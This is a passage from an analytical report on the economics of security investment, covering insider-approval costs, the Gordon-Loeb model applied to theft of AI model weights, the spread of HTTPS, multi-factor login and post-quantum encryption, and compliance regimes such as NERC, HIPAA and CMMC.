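Each of these savings has a drawback. Narrower access leaves 160 researchers needing other tools or different work. An approval that lasts all day gives a dishonest insider more time. If an approval takes only a minute, the approver may not have read the request, especially when almost every request is innocent. Web users likewise learned to click through security warnings because nearly all the warnings they saw were false alarms.

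Averages also hide the long delays that people remember. If 1 percent of the 1,000 daily requests wait two hours because the approver is asleep or in a meeting, ten researchers wait a total of 20 hours a day. They can do something else in the meantime, but they will be the most likely to ask a colleague for a login.

Even the most expensive arrangement might be worth it to the developer. At 67 hours a day, it would take nearly 17,000 hours over 250 working days, or about $3.3 million if staff time is worth $200 an hour. If a theft would cost the developer $200 million, roughly what Google spent on training Gemini Ultra, then by Herley's test the approvals pay for themselves once they cut the yearly chance of theft by more than 1.7 percentage points. With 40 people and one-minute approvals, a cut of less than a tenth of a point is enough.

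But nobody can measure that chance, and the lost hours are obvious. A manager with a late project can recover time immediately by getting the team exempted. Exempting ten researchers saves more than three staff-hours a day under the first arrangement, and it seems to add little risk because 190 people still follow the rule. But a thief needs only one exempt account, and the next team can make the same argument for an exemption.

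An AI developer can build its systems so that nobody can skip an approval or use someone else's login. This stops many workarounds, but Kirlappos and colleagues warn that rigid technical controls cause resentment when they get in the way of work. Researchers who can't bypass a control can still push to have it removed, and some will be senior enough to succeed.

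## Why do capable firms spend too little on security?

A manager who exempts a team from a security check saves time and leaves the company with most of the risk. Companies can shift risk to outsiders in the same way. Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) argued that insecurity is due at least as much to bad incentives as to technical shortcomings. A company with excellent engineers and plenty of money may still leave its systems weak because someone else bears the loss when they fail.

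### Who pays for a breach

Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, used cash machine fraud as one of his main examples. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security than the European banks but had much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively. The banks may have differed in other ways, but all of them controlled their own machines, and the American banks had the strongest reason to make them safe.

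Sometimes the victims are strangers, as with the hijacked home computers that weaken Herley's case for ignoring security advice. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's remark that people might happily spend $100 on software to protect their own computers but hardly $1 to stop attackers using those computers against Amazon or Microsoft. *Information Security Economics* describes a proposal from 2000 to treat insecure computers like air pollution and let people trade "vulnerability credits" as they trade carbon credits. The White House Council of Economic Advisers applied the same reasoning to companies in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), warning that externalities may lead to "rational underinvestment", in which firms act sensibly in their own interest but spend less than would be best for society.

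Firms bear part of the damage, but usually a modest amount. Sasha Romanosky's 2016 study of more than 12,000 cyber incidents estimated that a typical incident cost the firm less than $200,000, which was about 0.4 percent of its annual revenue and roughly what it spent on computer security in a year. A firm that doubled its security budget would therefore have to prevent about one typical incident a year to break even.

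The average loss looks much higher than the typical one. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) cites a 2001 survey in which organisations that estimated their losses put them at over $2 million on average. A few enormous losses can raise an average without changing the typical case, and organisations that had suffered badly may have been more willing to give a figure. Both sources count only the organisation's own losses, not those of its customers or anyone else. A theft of model weights would be one of the rare, large incidents, so the cost of a typical breach is a poor guide to how much it would cost.

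### Security that buyers cannot see

Customers could penalise insecure suppliers by taking their business elsewhere, but only if they could tell which suppliers were insecure. Anderson explains this problem with the economist George Akerlof's example of used cars. Suppose a town has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers offer the average, $2,000. Nobody will sell a good car at that price, so only bad cars are left, and the price falls to $1,000. Similarly, software buyers who cannot judge security will not pay extra for it, so a supplier that spends more on it loses money.

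*Cyber Risk and Security Investment* (2024), published by the Bank of Canada, models firms whose security spending protects both themselves and their clients, but whose clients cannot observe how much they spend. In the model, firms invest too little even though they may signal their spending to attract clients.

Wanting to look careful can also lead firms to overspend. Anderson noted that managers often buy security products they know to be second-rate, or even defective, because a well-known supplier's name makes them less likely to be fired if something goes wrong. Corporate lawyers praise this as due diligence. He also distrusted official security certificates when the supplier pays for the evaluation and can choose the most lenient evaluator. He cited the European banks as evidence that firms can spend more and be less protected. Anderson did not measure how much firms waste this way,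 but a firm can overspend on certificates and still underspend on whatever would stop a thief.

An AI developer's customers have even less reason to check its security. A bank's customers can lose their own money or data in a breach, while a business that pays to use an AI model may notice no difference after someone copies the weights.

### Protections that need other adopters

Some protections are worth little to a company until others use them too. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, describe the problem with a simple rule. If adopting a protection costs each user c, and it brings each user a benefit B(x) when a share x of all users have it, then a user who waits until it pays will adopt only when

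B(x) > c.

Adoption often has a tipping point because the benefit of adopting rises as more users adopt. Adoption continues without further help once it passes that point, but below it nobody adopts, even if a group of users would all gain by adopting together.

Protections that prove who sent a message are also less useful when some senders have not adopted them. If Bob receives an unsigned message that appears to come from Alice, it may be a forgery, or Alice may not sign her messages. Bob can reject all unsigned messages and lose contact with everyone who has not adopted signatures, or he can accept them and lose most of the benefit of checking.

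SSH, a tool for securely controlling a computer remotely, avoided this problem. Staff mostly use it to reach their own organisation's machines, so an organisation that switched to it got nearly the full benefit at once, whether or not others switched.

DNSSEC is still not widely adopted after 20 years. The domain name system converts a name such as example.com into the numerical address of a machine, and an attacker who forges the answer can send people to a false site. With DNSSEC, the operator of a domain signs its records, and the server that looks up the address for the user checks the signature. *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026), from APNIC, the body that allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, puts the rate of checking at 36 percent for 2025, but the share of domains with a complete chain of signatures at only 7 percent. *Towards an Industry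 Best Practice for DS Automation* (Jantzen and Thomassen, 2025) puts that share at 8 percent, and at 18 percent among the top thousand domains.

Signing a domain with DNSSEC protects only users whose lookup servers check signatures. *Measuring the Practical Impact of DNSSEC Deployment* (2013) points out that users whose servers handle DNSSEC badly can no longer reach a signed domain. Registries, which run the central directories for endings such as .com, also had little to gain. Ozment and Schechter cite an estimate that full deployment could double or triple the bandwidth a registry needed, with no obvious immediate benefit. Operators also have to coordinate with the registry when they replace their keys, and a mistake can take a domain offline.

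Technical skill does not remove these disincentives. CircleID's *DNSSEC Doesn't Need a Better Story* (2026) reports a survey of 905 domains in twelve sectors. Large cloud companies, which have plenty of engineers, had DNSSEC on 20.4 percent of their domains, compared with 33.8 percent for government bodies not subject to the American signing mandate. The samples for each sector were small.

Routing security also spread slowly at first, but adoption has since picked up. Networks announce to one another which internet addresses they can reach, and a false announcement can divert or disrupt traffic. Under a system called RPKI, the holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed record of which network may announce it. Other networks can then reject announcements that conflict with the record, a step called route validation.

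On 1 May 2024, Madory and Snijders (2024) reported in *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* that signed records for the first time covered most routes in IPv4, the older of the internet's two addressing systems. The share with a valid record was 60.3 percent in February 2026, according to APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026). By 5 December it was 71 percent, or 774,585 of 1,089,146 routes, according to APNIC's *IPv4 Routing Table Report* (2026). China contributed to the rise. Coverage there went from 4 to 81 percent between April and July, according to Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* (2026).

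Far fewer networks reject bad routes. In February, APNIC found route validation at only 26.6 percent of its measurement points. Publishing a record takes little effort and carries little risk, but a network that rejects routes may block legitimate traffic by mistake. Still, Kentik found that invalid routes rarely reach more than a third of the internet, because many of the largest networks do reject them. A limited number of large operators can therefore protect many smaller ones. DNSSEC signing has no such shortcut, because every domain needs its own signatures.

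Most protections for model weights are closer to SSH. A developer that restricts copying makes its own weights safer even if its rivals don't, so network effects are little excuse for waiting. The public gains less, though, if a thief can get a similar model from a less careful developer.

### How much should a firm spend?

Gordon and Loeb worked out how much a firm should spend if it counts only its own losses. In their model, v is the probability that an attack succeeds against the firm's existing defences, and S(z, v) is the probability after it spends a further z on security. L is the loss from a successful attack, multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks. The firm chooses z to maximise

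[v − S(z, v)]L − z.

In Gordon and Loeb's model, the net benefit of security spending is the expected loss it prevents minus the spending itself. They assume that each additional dollar reduces the risk, but by less than the dollar before. The firm should stop when another dollar would prevent only a dollar of expected loss.

They solved the problem for two families of S. The first is S = v/(αz + 1)^β, where α and β measure how effectively money reduces risk, and the second is S = v^(αz + 1). In both, the best z is never more than vL/e, or about 37 percent of vL, the loss the firm would expect if it spent nothing more. The limit is often lower, and in the first family it is 25 percent when β = 1.

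In the second family, protecting extremely vulnerable information can cost so much that the firm does best to spend nothing. Gordon and Loeb give the example of a company trying to sell one of its divisions. The secret could leak from so many sources that guarding it may not be worthwhile. An AI developer might reach the same conclusion about algorithmic insights that its researchers can pass on in conversation.

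Gordon and Loeb left open whether the 37 percent limit applies to every S that meets their conditions. Willemson showed that it does not in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006), constructing cases in which the best spending comes arbitrarily close to 50 percent of the expected loss. These cases resemble threats that a large enough budget can eliminate. When he relaxed one technical condition on the smoothness of S, the best spending could come arbitrarily close to 100 percent. He also saw no reason to assume that either of the original families describes a real threat. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) replaces the original model's simplified static setting with attacks that come in clusters.

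Gordon and Loeb acknowledge other limits of the original model. Firms have no simple way to estimate the probabilities, and the model is not meant for catastrophic losses, because a firm might pay more than the expected loss to avoid one. The model also assumes that firms can buy security in small amounts, with no fixed costs. That is reasonable for extra staff time but not for a shielded building. If the fixed cost is high enough, a firm that considers only its own losses will buy nothing.

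The 37 percent figure is therefore a poor budgeting rule for an AI developer. The model is more useful for showing what happens when a firm leaves other people's losses out of L, the loss from a breach. Under Gordon and Loeb's conditions, lowering L always reduces spending, unless the firm was already spending nothing.

### What stolen weights cost, and whom

A worked example shows how large the effect can be. All its inputs are illustrative, not estimates for any real developer. Suppose that someone is certain to try to steal a developer's weights and has a 30 percent chance of succeeding if the developer spends nothing more, so v = 0.3. Let S = v/(αz + 1), with α equal to 1 per $10 million, which means that the first $10 million halves the risk. The best spending is then

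z = (√(αvL) − 1)/α.

If a theft would cost the developer $10 billion, αvL is 300, and its square root is about 17.3. The developer should spend 16.3 times $10 million, or about $163 million, which leaves a risk of 0.3/17.3, or 1.7 percent. If society's total loss, including the developer's, is $100 billion, the best amount to spend is about $538 million, which leaves a risk of 0.55 percent.

The table adds two smaller private losses. Its last column assumes that a theft does $100 billion of harm in every case.

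| Loss the developer counts | Best spending | Remaining risk | Expected harm to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $14 million | 12% | $12 billion |
| $1 billion | $45 million | 5.5% | $5.5 billion |
| $10 billion | $163 million | 1.7% | $1.7 billion |
| $100 billion | $538 million | 0.55% | $0.55 billion |

Raising spending from $163 million to $538 million costs $375 million and prevents about $1.2 billion of expected harm. But if the developer bears only a tenth of that harm, it saves just $118 million and ends up about $256 million worse off. Its managers could fully understand the danger and still decide against the extra spending.

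The results depend heavily on α. If security were ten times as expensive, a developer with $10 billion at stake should spend $448 million and would still face a 5.5 percent risk.

When a developer's model weights are stolen, its private loss may be well below the public one because the thief takes only a copy. The developer can keep selling access to the model and does not have to pay to train it again, so the training cost is a poor measure of its loss. It may lose sales to whoever offers the copy, part of its lead over rivals, and some of its reputation. But a foreign government that used the copy secretly might take no customers from it, and the developer might never discover the theft. If criminals used the model for fraud or cyberattacks, most of the victims could be people who had never dealt with the developer. Some developers may have much more to lose than most, which would move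 them down the table, but they would reach the last row only if they bore the whole public loss.

Large, indivisible projects can widen the gap. Suppose the developer in the third row could build an isolated facility for $1 billion and cut the remaining risk from 1.7 to 0.1 percent. This would prevent about $1.6 billion of expected harm to society, but only $160 million of the developer's own expected loss. The facility would be a bad investment for the developer even though its benefit to society exceeds its cost. Several of RAND's measures against the most capable states are large, indivisible projects like this one.

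### The cost of arriving late

Gordon and Loeb's model covers a single moment, so it leaves out any advantage from reaching the market first. Anderson thought this advantage explained a good deal of insecure software. A computer platform with many users attracts developers, and their programs attract more users, who then find it expensive to leave. Security can delay the platform's release and make programs harder to write, just when the company most needs to attract users and developers quickly. Anderson described the resulting strategy as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", and considered it perfectly rational in many such markets.

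For an AI developer in a race, the cost of a control includes any delay it causes. If a developer would lose $10 billion from a theft, a $10 million control pays for itself by cutting the chance of theft by 0.1 percentage points. If the control also delays a new model by a month, and that delay loses the developer $100 million to a rival, it has to cut the chance by 1.1 points. For a developer whose risk is already down to 1.7 percent, that means removing nearly two thirds of the remaining risk.

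Much of that $100 million is not lost to society, because the rival earns it instead, but the developer still counts all of it as a loss. If every developer had to accept the same delay, none would fall behind the others, which is one argument for common rules.

Being first may matter less for AI models than it did for operating systems. A business that can easily switch models may come back once the delayed model is released, so the developer loses a month's sales rather than the whole market. A race can also make security more valuable, since a leading developer has more to lose if a competitor steals its model. But developers immediately notice delays, such as hours lost to approvals, while a theft may never happen. Competition is therefore a much stronger reason to put off controls that slow research, such as two-party approval, than to put off hardware login keys.

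## Which technical changes made protections spread?

Netscape introduced HTTPS in the mid-1990s, mainly to protect payments and logins. In 2015, still only 30 to 45 percent of the pages people loaded in Google's Chrome browser used it. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) puts the share at 95 to 99 percent by around 2020. Visitors didn't have to do anything, but the people running the websites had to switch them to HTTPS. A few organisations first made switching much easier, then made it awkward to avoid.

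### What a certificate used to cost

To offer HTTPS, a website needs a certificate from a certificate authority, an organisation that browsers trust to vouch for the site's public key. *Let's Encrypt*, by Aas, Barnes and colleagues, reports that in 2015 the five largest commercial authorities charged an average of $178 a year for a certificate covering a single domain name. The site's operator also had to generate a key, prove control of the domain, wait for the certificate (sometimes for days) and install it using obscure commands. Installation alone often took over an hour.

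The operator had to repeat all this every year or so. About 20 percent of certificates lapsed before anyone renewed them, and visitors then saw a browser warning. A 2013 study also found that operators had correctly configured only 45 percent of the certificates on HTTPS servers.

None of this was much trouble for a bank, but it was a bad deal for a walking club, which paid while its visitors got most of the benefit. Without HTTPS, anyone controlling the network between a visitor and the site can read the pages or insert malicious code into them. The club loses little if that happens, so, like the owner of a hijacked home computer, it has little incentive to prevent it.

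### What Let's Encrypt automated

Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority run by a non-profit organisation, opened to the public in December 2015. Its certificates are free and issued automatically. A program on the website's server requests a certificate, and Let's Encrypt replies with a test that only someone in control of the domain can pass, such as putting a particular file on the site. If the server passes, Let's Encrypt issues the certificate, which the program can install and later renew.

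Let's Encrypt certificates last only 90 days, partly to encourage automated renewal, since few people want to renew by hand every quarter. In January 2019, 2.2 percent of the popular sites using Let's Encrypt had expired certificates, compared with 3.9 percent of all HTTPS sites.

Aas and colleagues, several of whom founded Let's Encrypt, argue that its free certificates and its automation depended on each other. Having staff check each request would have cost too much for certificates to be free. If certificates had cost money, a company hosting millions of websites would have had to arrange payment for each one, and an expired credit card could have stopped a renewal. The non-profit spent about $3 million in 2018, not counting donated services, or about two cents for each of the 155 million domain names its certificates covered by January 2019.

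Let's Encrypt also avoided the problem of protections that are worthless until others adopt them. An established certificate authority vouched for it, so nearly all browsers accepted its certificates immediately. DANE, a rival scheme that depends on DNSSEC, required changes to both websites and browsers. No major browser supported it, and almost no websites adopted it.

Many small websites run on a hosting company's machines, and their owners could not have installed a certificate themselves. By 2019 about 200 hosting companies had built Let's Encrypt into their services, and some very large ones gave every customer HTTPS without being asked.

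*HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail* (Mirian, Thompson and colleagues, 2018) compared hosting companies in August 2017. Outside the 10,000 most popular sites, 45 percent of sites supported HTTPS. The share was 80.6 percent at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites and turned HTTPS on automatically at no charge. It was 23.8 percent at GoDaddy, which charged extra for HTTPS on several plans and left it out of its cheapest one. But the French company OVH also turned HTTPS on automatically and reached only 49.2 percent, so the default does not fully explain the differences between hosts. Website owners who care about security may also choose different hosts from those who don't. Mirian and colleagues calculated that if the 20 largest hosts moved all their smaller customers to HTTPS, the share outside the top 10,000 would rise to 69 percent.

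### How browsers put pressure on websites

In 2014 Google began ranking HTTPS sites slightly higher in its search results, a change it called "a very lightweight signal" (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*). Browser makers also restricted some new features to HTTPS sites. In early 2017 Chrome and Firefox started warning people who were about to type a password or card number into an unencrypted page.

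Google then tightened Chrome's treatment of unencrypted pages in stages. According to Decipher's *Google Chrome to Enable HTTPS Default Browsing* (2025), Chrome labelled these pages "Not Secure" from 2018, and from 2021 it tried HTTPS first when someone typed an address. In 2022 Google added an optional setting that shows a warning before Chrome opens an unencrypted site. It turned this setting on for everyone in October 2026 (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, 2026). DeBlasio and colleagues note that people can overlook the "Not Secure" label, and that it appears only after the connection has exposed their data.

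Cheap certificates came before Google's strictest warning and made it practical to penalise websites that still lacked them. If Google had introduced that warning in 2015, it would have interrupted more than half of all page loads, and people would have learned to dismiss it. By the time Google tested it in 2025, the typical user saw fewer than one warning a week.

### How much did each change contribute?

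The table shows how far HTTPS spread. The 2026 figure comes from TechnologyChecker's *HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), which uses Cloudflare's data and counts traffic differently from Google.

| Date | Share using HTTPS | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 30–45% | Page loads in Chrome | Thompson and colleagues |
| 2019 | 72–95% | Page loads in Chrome | Aas and colleagues |
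| Around 2020 | 95–99% | Page loads in Chrome | Thompson and colleagues |
| 2025 | 97% on Linux, 98% on Windows, over 99% on Android and Mac | Page loads in Chrome, public sites only | Thompson and colleagues |
| July–September 2026 | 98.9% | Web traffic from people, as opposed to bots | TechnologyChecker |

Several organisations were pushing for HTTPS at once and nobody ran an experiment on the whole web, so their separate effects are hard to estimate. Let's Encrypt cannot directly account for most of the growth in HTTPS page loads. In January 2019 it supplied certificates to 35 percent of the HTTPS sites among the million most popular, but these sites handled only 3.6 percent of secure connections from users of a test version of Firefox. Most connections went to very large sites, which bought their certificates elsewhere. Aas and colleagues also found that three quarters of the long-established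 popular sites using Let's Encrypt had previously used a certificate from another authority.

Let's Encrypt probably mattered much more to small sites than to large ones. Between April 2016 and February 2017, the share of the top million sites offering HTTPS rose from 30 to 40 percent, and the share sending visitors to it automatically rose from 5 to 10 percent. Felt and colleagues attribute the growth among smaller sites to Let's Encrypt and to publishing platforms such as Squarespace. For the largest sites, they credit public demand and the features that browsers reserved for HTTPS. These are informed judgements rather than measurements, and Felt and colleagues don't estimate the effect of search ranking.

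Other causes also contributed to the spread of HTTPS. The number of popular sites with certificates was growing in 2012 and 2013, before Let's Encrypt existed. A White House policy led American government sites to move to HTTPS faster than the private sector did, according to 18F's *tracking the us governments progress on moving https* (2017). There is good evidence that the changes worked as a whole, but it does not show how much HTTPS would have spread without any one of them.

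### Designing a warning that people obey

Researchers can measure the effect of browser warnings precisely, because a browser maker can show different designs to different users and count what they do. *Alice in Warningland* (2013), by Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt, examined more than 25 million real warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through fewer than a quarter of the malware and phishing warnings, although earlier laboratory studies had suggested that people ignore most warnings.

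Users were less careful when a site's certificate had a problem. Firefox users clicked through 33 percent of these warnings, and Chrome users clicked through 70 percent. The two browsers may attract different people, but their warnings also differed. Firefox required more steps to continue, and it could remember an exception permanently, so people saw fewer repeated warnings about the same site.

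Felt and other Google researchers then tested six alternative warnings in Chrome. Showing a copy of Firefox's warning instead of the usual one reduced the share of users who clicked through from 68 to 56 percent, closing about a third of the gap between the browsers. Pictures of a policeman or a burglar made little difference.

A later redesign had simpler text and a prominent button leading back to safety, and it hid the option to continue behind a link marked "Advanced". Mirian and colleagues report that it stopped 30 percent more users from clicking through. Felt's team had also wanted people to understand the danger but admitted that they had largely failed at this, so the redesign, like WhatsApp's encryption, made people safer without informing them much better.

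### Logging in with more than a password

Multi-factor login requires proof of identity besides the password, such as a code sent by text message, a prompt on a phone or a hardware key. Few people turn it on voluntarily. Google introduced it for ordinary accounts in 2011, but in January 2018 one of its engineers said fewer than 10 percent of active accounts used it. Twitter reported a rate of 2.3 percent for the second half of 2020.

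Adoption of multi-factor login rose quickly when companies required it. In 2021 Google enrolled more than 150 million people automatically and made multi-factor login compulsory for two million YouTube creators. GitHub, where programmers store and share code, began requiring it from contributors in 2023 and later said that about 95 percent of those told to enrol had done so. These figures are fairly dependable because a company can easily count how many accounts use a login method.

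The security benefit is harder to establish. Google said in 2022 that break-ins had fallen by half among the people it had enrolled automatically. But it had started with accounts that already had a suitable backup method, and it did not publish a comparison with similar accounts it had not enrolled.

A 2019 study by researchers at Google and two American universities examined about 350,000 real attempts to take over Google accounts. Codes sent by text message blocked 96 percent of bulk phishing attacks and 76 percent of targeted ones. Prompts on a phone blocked 99 percent of bulk phishing attacks and 90 percent of targeted ones. But 38 percent of users did not have their phone with them when Google asked for a second proof of identity.

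Google also moved its own staff to hardware keys, and by early 2017 it required all of them to use one. In 2018 it told the journalist Brian Krebs that its more than 85,000 employees had had no reported or confirmed takeovers of work accounts since then. This is Google's own account, which gives no figure for earlier years and would miss any takeover that nobody noticed. But there is good reason to expect a large effect, because a hardware key's response works only for the genuine website. A fake site cannot reuse it, even if the site fools the employee.

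The keys were also easier to use than what they replaced. Google's 2016 study of the change found that touching a key was quicker than typing a one-time code, and that employees needed less technical support. The new rule therefore used less of the compliance budget than the old one. Two-party approval has this advantage only if it replaces a slower procedure.

### What happens when researchers report a flaw

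If organisations leave systems vulnerable because they do not know about the problem, telling them should help. Researchers have tested this by scanning the internet for vulnerable systems, emailing some of the owners and comparing them with owners who were not emailed.

One of the first tests of whether emailing operators gets them to patch followed Heartbleed, a flaw discovered in 2014 in widely used encryption software that let attackers read parts of a server's memory. It affected an estimated 24 to 55 percent of popular HTTPS sites, and newspapers around the world covered it. A few weeks later, Zakir Durumeric and colleagues emailed the operators of some of the systems that were still vulnerable. In just over a week, 39.5 percent of the emailed group installed the patch, compared with 26.8 percent of the group that was not emailed. The emails raised patching by almost half, but about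 60 percent of the operators who received one had still not patched.

Patching was also not enough, because an attacker might already have copied a site's private key. Operators still needed to create a new key and get a new certificate. Mirian and colleagues cite research showing that operators were slow to do this, and that many who got a new certificate reused the old key.

*You've Got Vulnerability* (2016), by Frank Li and colleagues, compared ways of notifying the owners of vulnerable systems. Writing directly to the owner with full details worked best. It led an additional 11 percent of contacts to act, compared with a group that received no message. Most recipients still took no action, those who did often fixed only some of their systems, and reminders did not help. Emails take so little effort to send that these gains are worth having, but each one requires its recipient to make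 a decision and do unplanned work, which Let's Encrypt and the hosting companies avoided.

### The switch to post-quantum encryption

The web is now going through a similar change, to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break the public-key methods that HTTPS has traditionally used. Nobody is known to have one yet, but an eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic today and could decrypt it later with such a computer. HTTPS needs post-quantum methods for two separate jobs: agreeing on the keys that encrypt a connection and proving the website's identity.

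The first job is well advanced. Cloudflare has supported post-quantum key agreement by default since 2022, according to heise's *Cloudflare aims for full quantum security by 2029*. Browser makers later added it through ordinary updates, so hardly any users can have chosen it. It covered most human traffic to Cloudflare's network for the first time in late October 2025, according to Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025), and 73 percent by December 2026, according to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026).

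Progress has been much slower where each website owner has to upgrade a server. When someone visits a site that uses Cloudflare, the browser connects to Cloudflare, which may then make a second connection to the site's own server. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare has two post-quantum charts. Only one counts requests* (2026) reports that in September about 70 percent of browser traffic reaching Cloudflare used post-quantum key agreement, but only about 15 percent of customers' servers supported it. The first figure counts requests and the second counts servers, so the difference does not measure the share of visits that lose protection on the way. Even so, adoption is far ahead on the connection between browsers and Cloudflare, which a few large companies control.

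The post-quantum change has barely begun for the second job, proving a website's identity. The 73 percent of connections that use post-quantum keys still rely on older kinds of certificate. Cloudflare (2026) has moved its deadline for the whole change up from 2029 to 2027 because AI-accelerated research has made it more urgent.

Browser makers are again using their control over which certificates to accept. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (3 December 2026) announced that Chrome will stop trusting an older type of certificate authority key, ECDSA P-256, from 15 March 2027. Visitors to a website whose certificate depends on such a key will see a full-page warning. The rule does not cover all older certificates, and the replacement does not have to be post-quantum. Google expects post-quantum certificates to become available in early 2027 and says most other major browsers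 have announced support for them.

Affected website owners therefore have just over three months to replace their certificates or risk losing visitors. This is a much stronger reason to act than an email from a researcher. Owners whose sites replace certificates automatically may have little to do, but those who still install them by hand will have to do so at short notice.

### What the successes have in common

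HTTPS and post-quantum key agreement spread furthest where users had no decision to make. Both also took little to maintain after the initial work. A single organisation could make the change for many others, as hosting companies did for their customers and browser makers did for their users. Google's hardware keys differ slightly because employees have to touch them, but the company could refuse logins without one.

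These features come from protections that spread, but DNSSEC, which did not, also asks nothing of ordinary users and lets a large operator sign many domains at once. An operator that turned it on for all its customers would take on upkeep and a risk of outages, and would gain little in return. The power to switch others is therefore not enough if using it creates too much work or risk for the operator.

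The organisation with that power also needs a reason to use it to protect people. Google's business depends on people feeling safe on the web, Cloudflare sells security, and sponsors paid for Let's Encrypt. Meta had the same power over Instagram's messages but used it to remove encryption.

An AI developer has this kind of power over its own staff and servers, so it can require hardware keys and block every other way of logging in.

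Browser makers can turn visitors away from a website that does not comply. No one has equivalent power over AI developers, though the few companies that supply their chips and cloud servers may come closest. If these suppliers turned on confidential computing by default, and it did not slow the machines much, it could reach several developers without each having to decide to adopt it.

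## When have laws, contracts and audits changed security practice?

Governments and industry bodies can press companies to improve their security by penalising those that fall short or refusing to deal with them, much as browser makers did with websites. A compliance regime consists of security requirements, a body that checks whether companies meet them, and penalties or lost benefits for those that don't. The United States has run such regimes in several industries for decades.

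*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, compares security regimes. Its text gives the number of regimes as seven, but its list has eight: electricity, health care, payment cards, chemical plants, nuclear power, defence contracting, contractors with classified information, and cloud services for federal agencies. The detailed comparison leaves out cloud services. Governments or industries created most of these regimes because they thought companies would otherwise spend too little on security. The study identifies four elements that a regime needs.

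| Element | What it requires | Forms it can take |
|---|---|---|
| A capable overseer | Legal authority, expertise and enough staff | A government agency, an industry body or a mixture |
| Clear requirements | Standards for what companies must protect | Detailed instructions, required outcomes, or rules scaled to risk |
| Verification | A way to find out whether companies comply | Outside audits, incident reports, automated scans, self-attestation |
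| Enforcement | Consequences for companies that don't comply | Fines, loss of a licence or contract, public disclosure |

Where one of these was weak, Mitch and colleagues found less compliance and more security gaps. But they could not firmly conclude which regime protects best, because there is little public data on how secure the regulated companies are. The cases are better evidence of what makes companies follow rules than of how many attacks the rules prevent.

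### Overseers without enough power or staff

In 1965 a power failure in Ontario left more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States without electricity. Government investigators recommended voluntary reliability measures, which led the electricity industry to set up the body now called NERC. Utilities had good reason to cooperate, because they share power when demand is high and one that spends too little on reliability or security can endanger the whole grid. Some still did not fully follow NERC's standards, and NERC could not legally force them to.

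NERC asked Congress for that power and got it in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history and 40 years after the Ontario failure. An industry body can have reason to want penalties for its own industry, because a utility that already pays for security gains when its neighbours have to pay too.

The industry still drafts the standards, and the federal government approves and enforces them. This draws on the utilities' expertise but may produce weaker rules. In 2019 Congress's auditors found that NERC's cybersecurity standards did not fully cover the practices recommended by a leading standards organisation. Mitch and colleagues do not measure compliance before and after 2005, so this case is stronger evidence that voluntary standards fell short than that mandatory standards worked.

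Health care had binding rules but too few investigators to enforce them. The health privacy law HIPAA applies to more than a million providers, insurers and related organisations. Between 2010 and 2023, the number of federal investigators fell by 30 percent, while complaints and reported incidents rose substantially. At one point there were 60 investigators, or one for more than 16,000 organisations.

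In HIPAA's early years, the health department mostly relied on organisations to assess themselves. When it began auditing a sample, it found widespread non-compliance, and many of the organisations lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. Some smaller providers had struggled to carry out the required risk assessments because they had no security experts. In 2024 the department's inspector general concluded that its audits were too narrow to show how well organisations protected electronic records.

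The problem with federal security oversight of chemical plants was that its authority was temporary. The programme covered sites holding large enough quantities of dangerous chemicals, and more than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of such sites. It set 18 outcomes, such as deterring theft and controlling access. Each site could choose how to achieve them, but government staff reviewed its plan and worked with its managers to improve it. Congress let the programme's authority expire in 2023, so the agency running it could no longer enforce the standards.

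The cloud programme had too little capacity for the number of suppliers seeking approval. Approvals took so long that some federal agencies used unapproved services instead. Employees studied by Kirlappos and colleagues similarly borrowed logins while waiting for access.

### Self-attestation in defence contracting

Defence contracting provides the most detailed evidence on self-attestation, in which a company declares that it meets requirements without an outside check. Contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified military information must meet 110 NIST requirements, and the Pentagon at first relied on self-attestation. In 2019 its inspector general audited a sample of contractors and found that they did not consistently apply the required controls. Mitch and colleagues list missing multi-factor login, inadequate handling of vulnerabilities and poor protection of the information itself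 among the failings. The contractors had already agreed to these protections in their contracts, so the requirement alone had not ensured that they applied them.

The Pentagon responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), under which accredited private firms would inspect many contractors before they could win work. MITRE (2024), a non-profit that does research for the US government, called independent, in-person audits a "fundamental necessity" in its comments on the plan. The programme has progressed slowly and with interruptions. The table draws on two notices in the US government's official journal of federal rules (Federal Register; Federal Register, 2025) and on *About CMMC* from the Department of War (the Pentagon's newer name).

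| Date | What the Pentagon did |
|---|---|
| September 2020 | Published an interim rule on assessing contractors' cybersecurity |
| November 2021 | Suspended pilots of the first version of CMMC |
| December 2023 | Proposed a second version |
| December 2024 | Put the new programme rule into effect |
| November 2025 | Began Phase I, which relies on self-assessment |
| July 2026 | Suspended Phase II, four months before outside assessments were due to begin |

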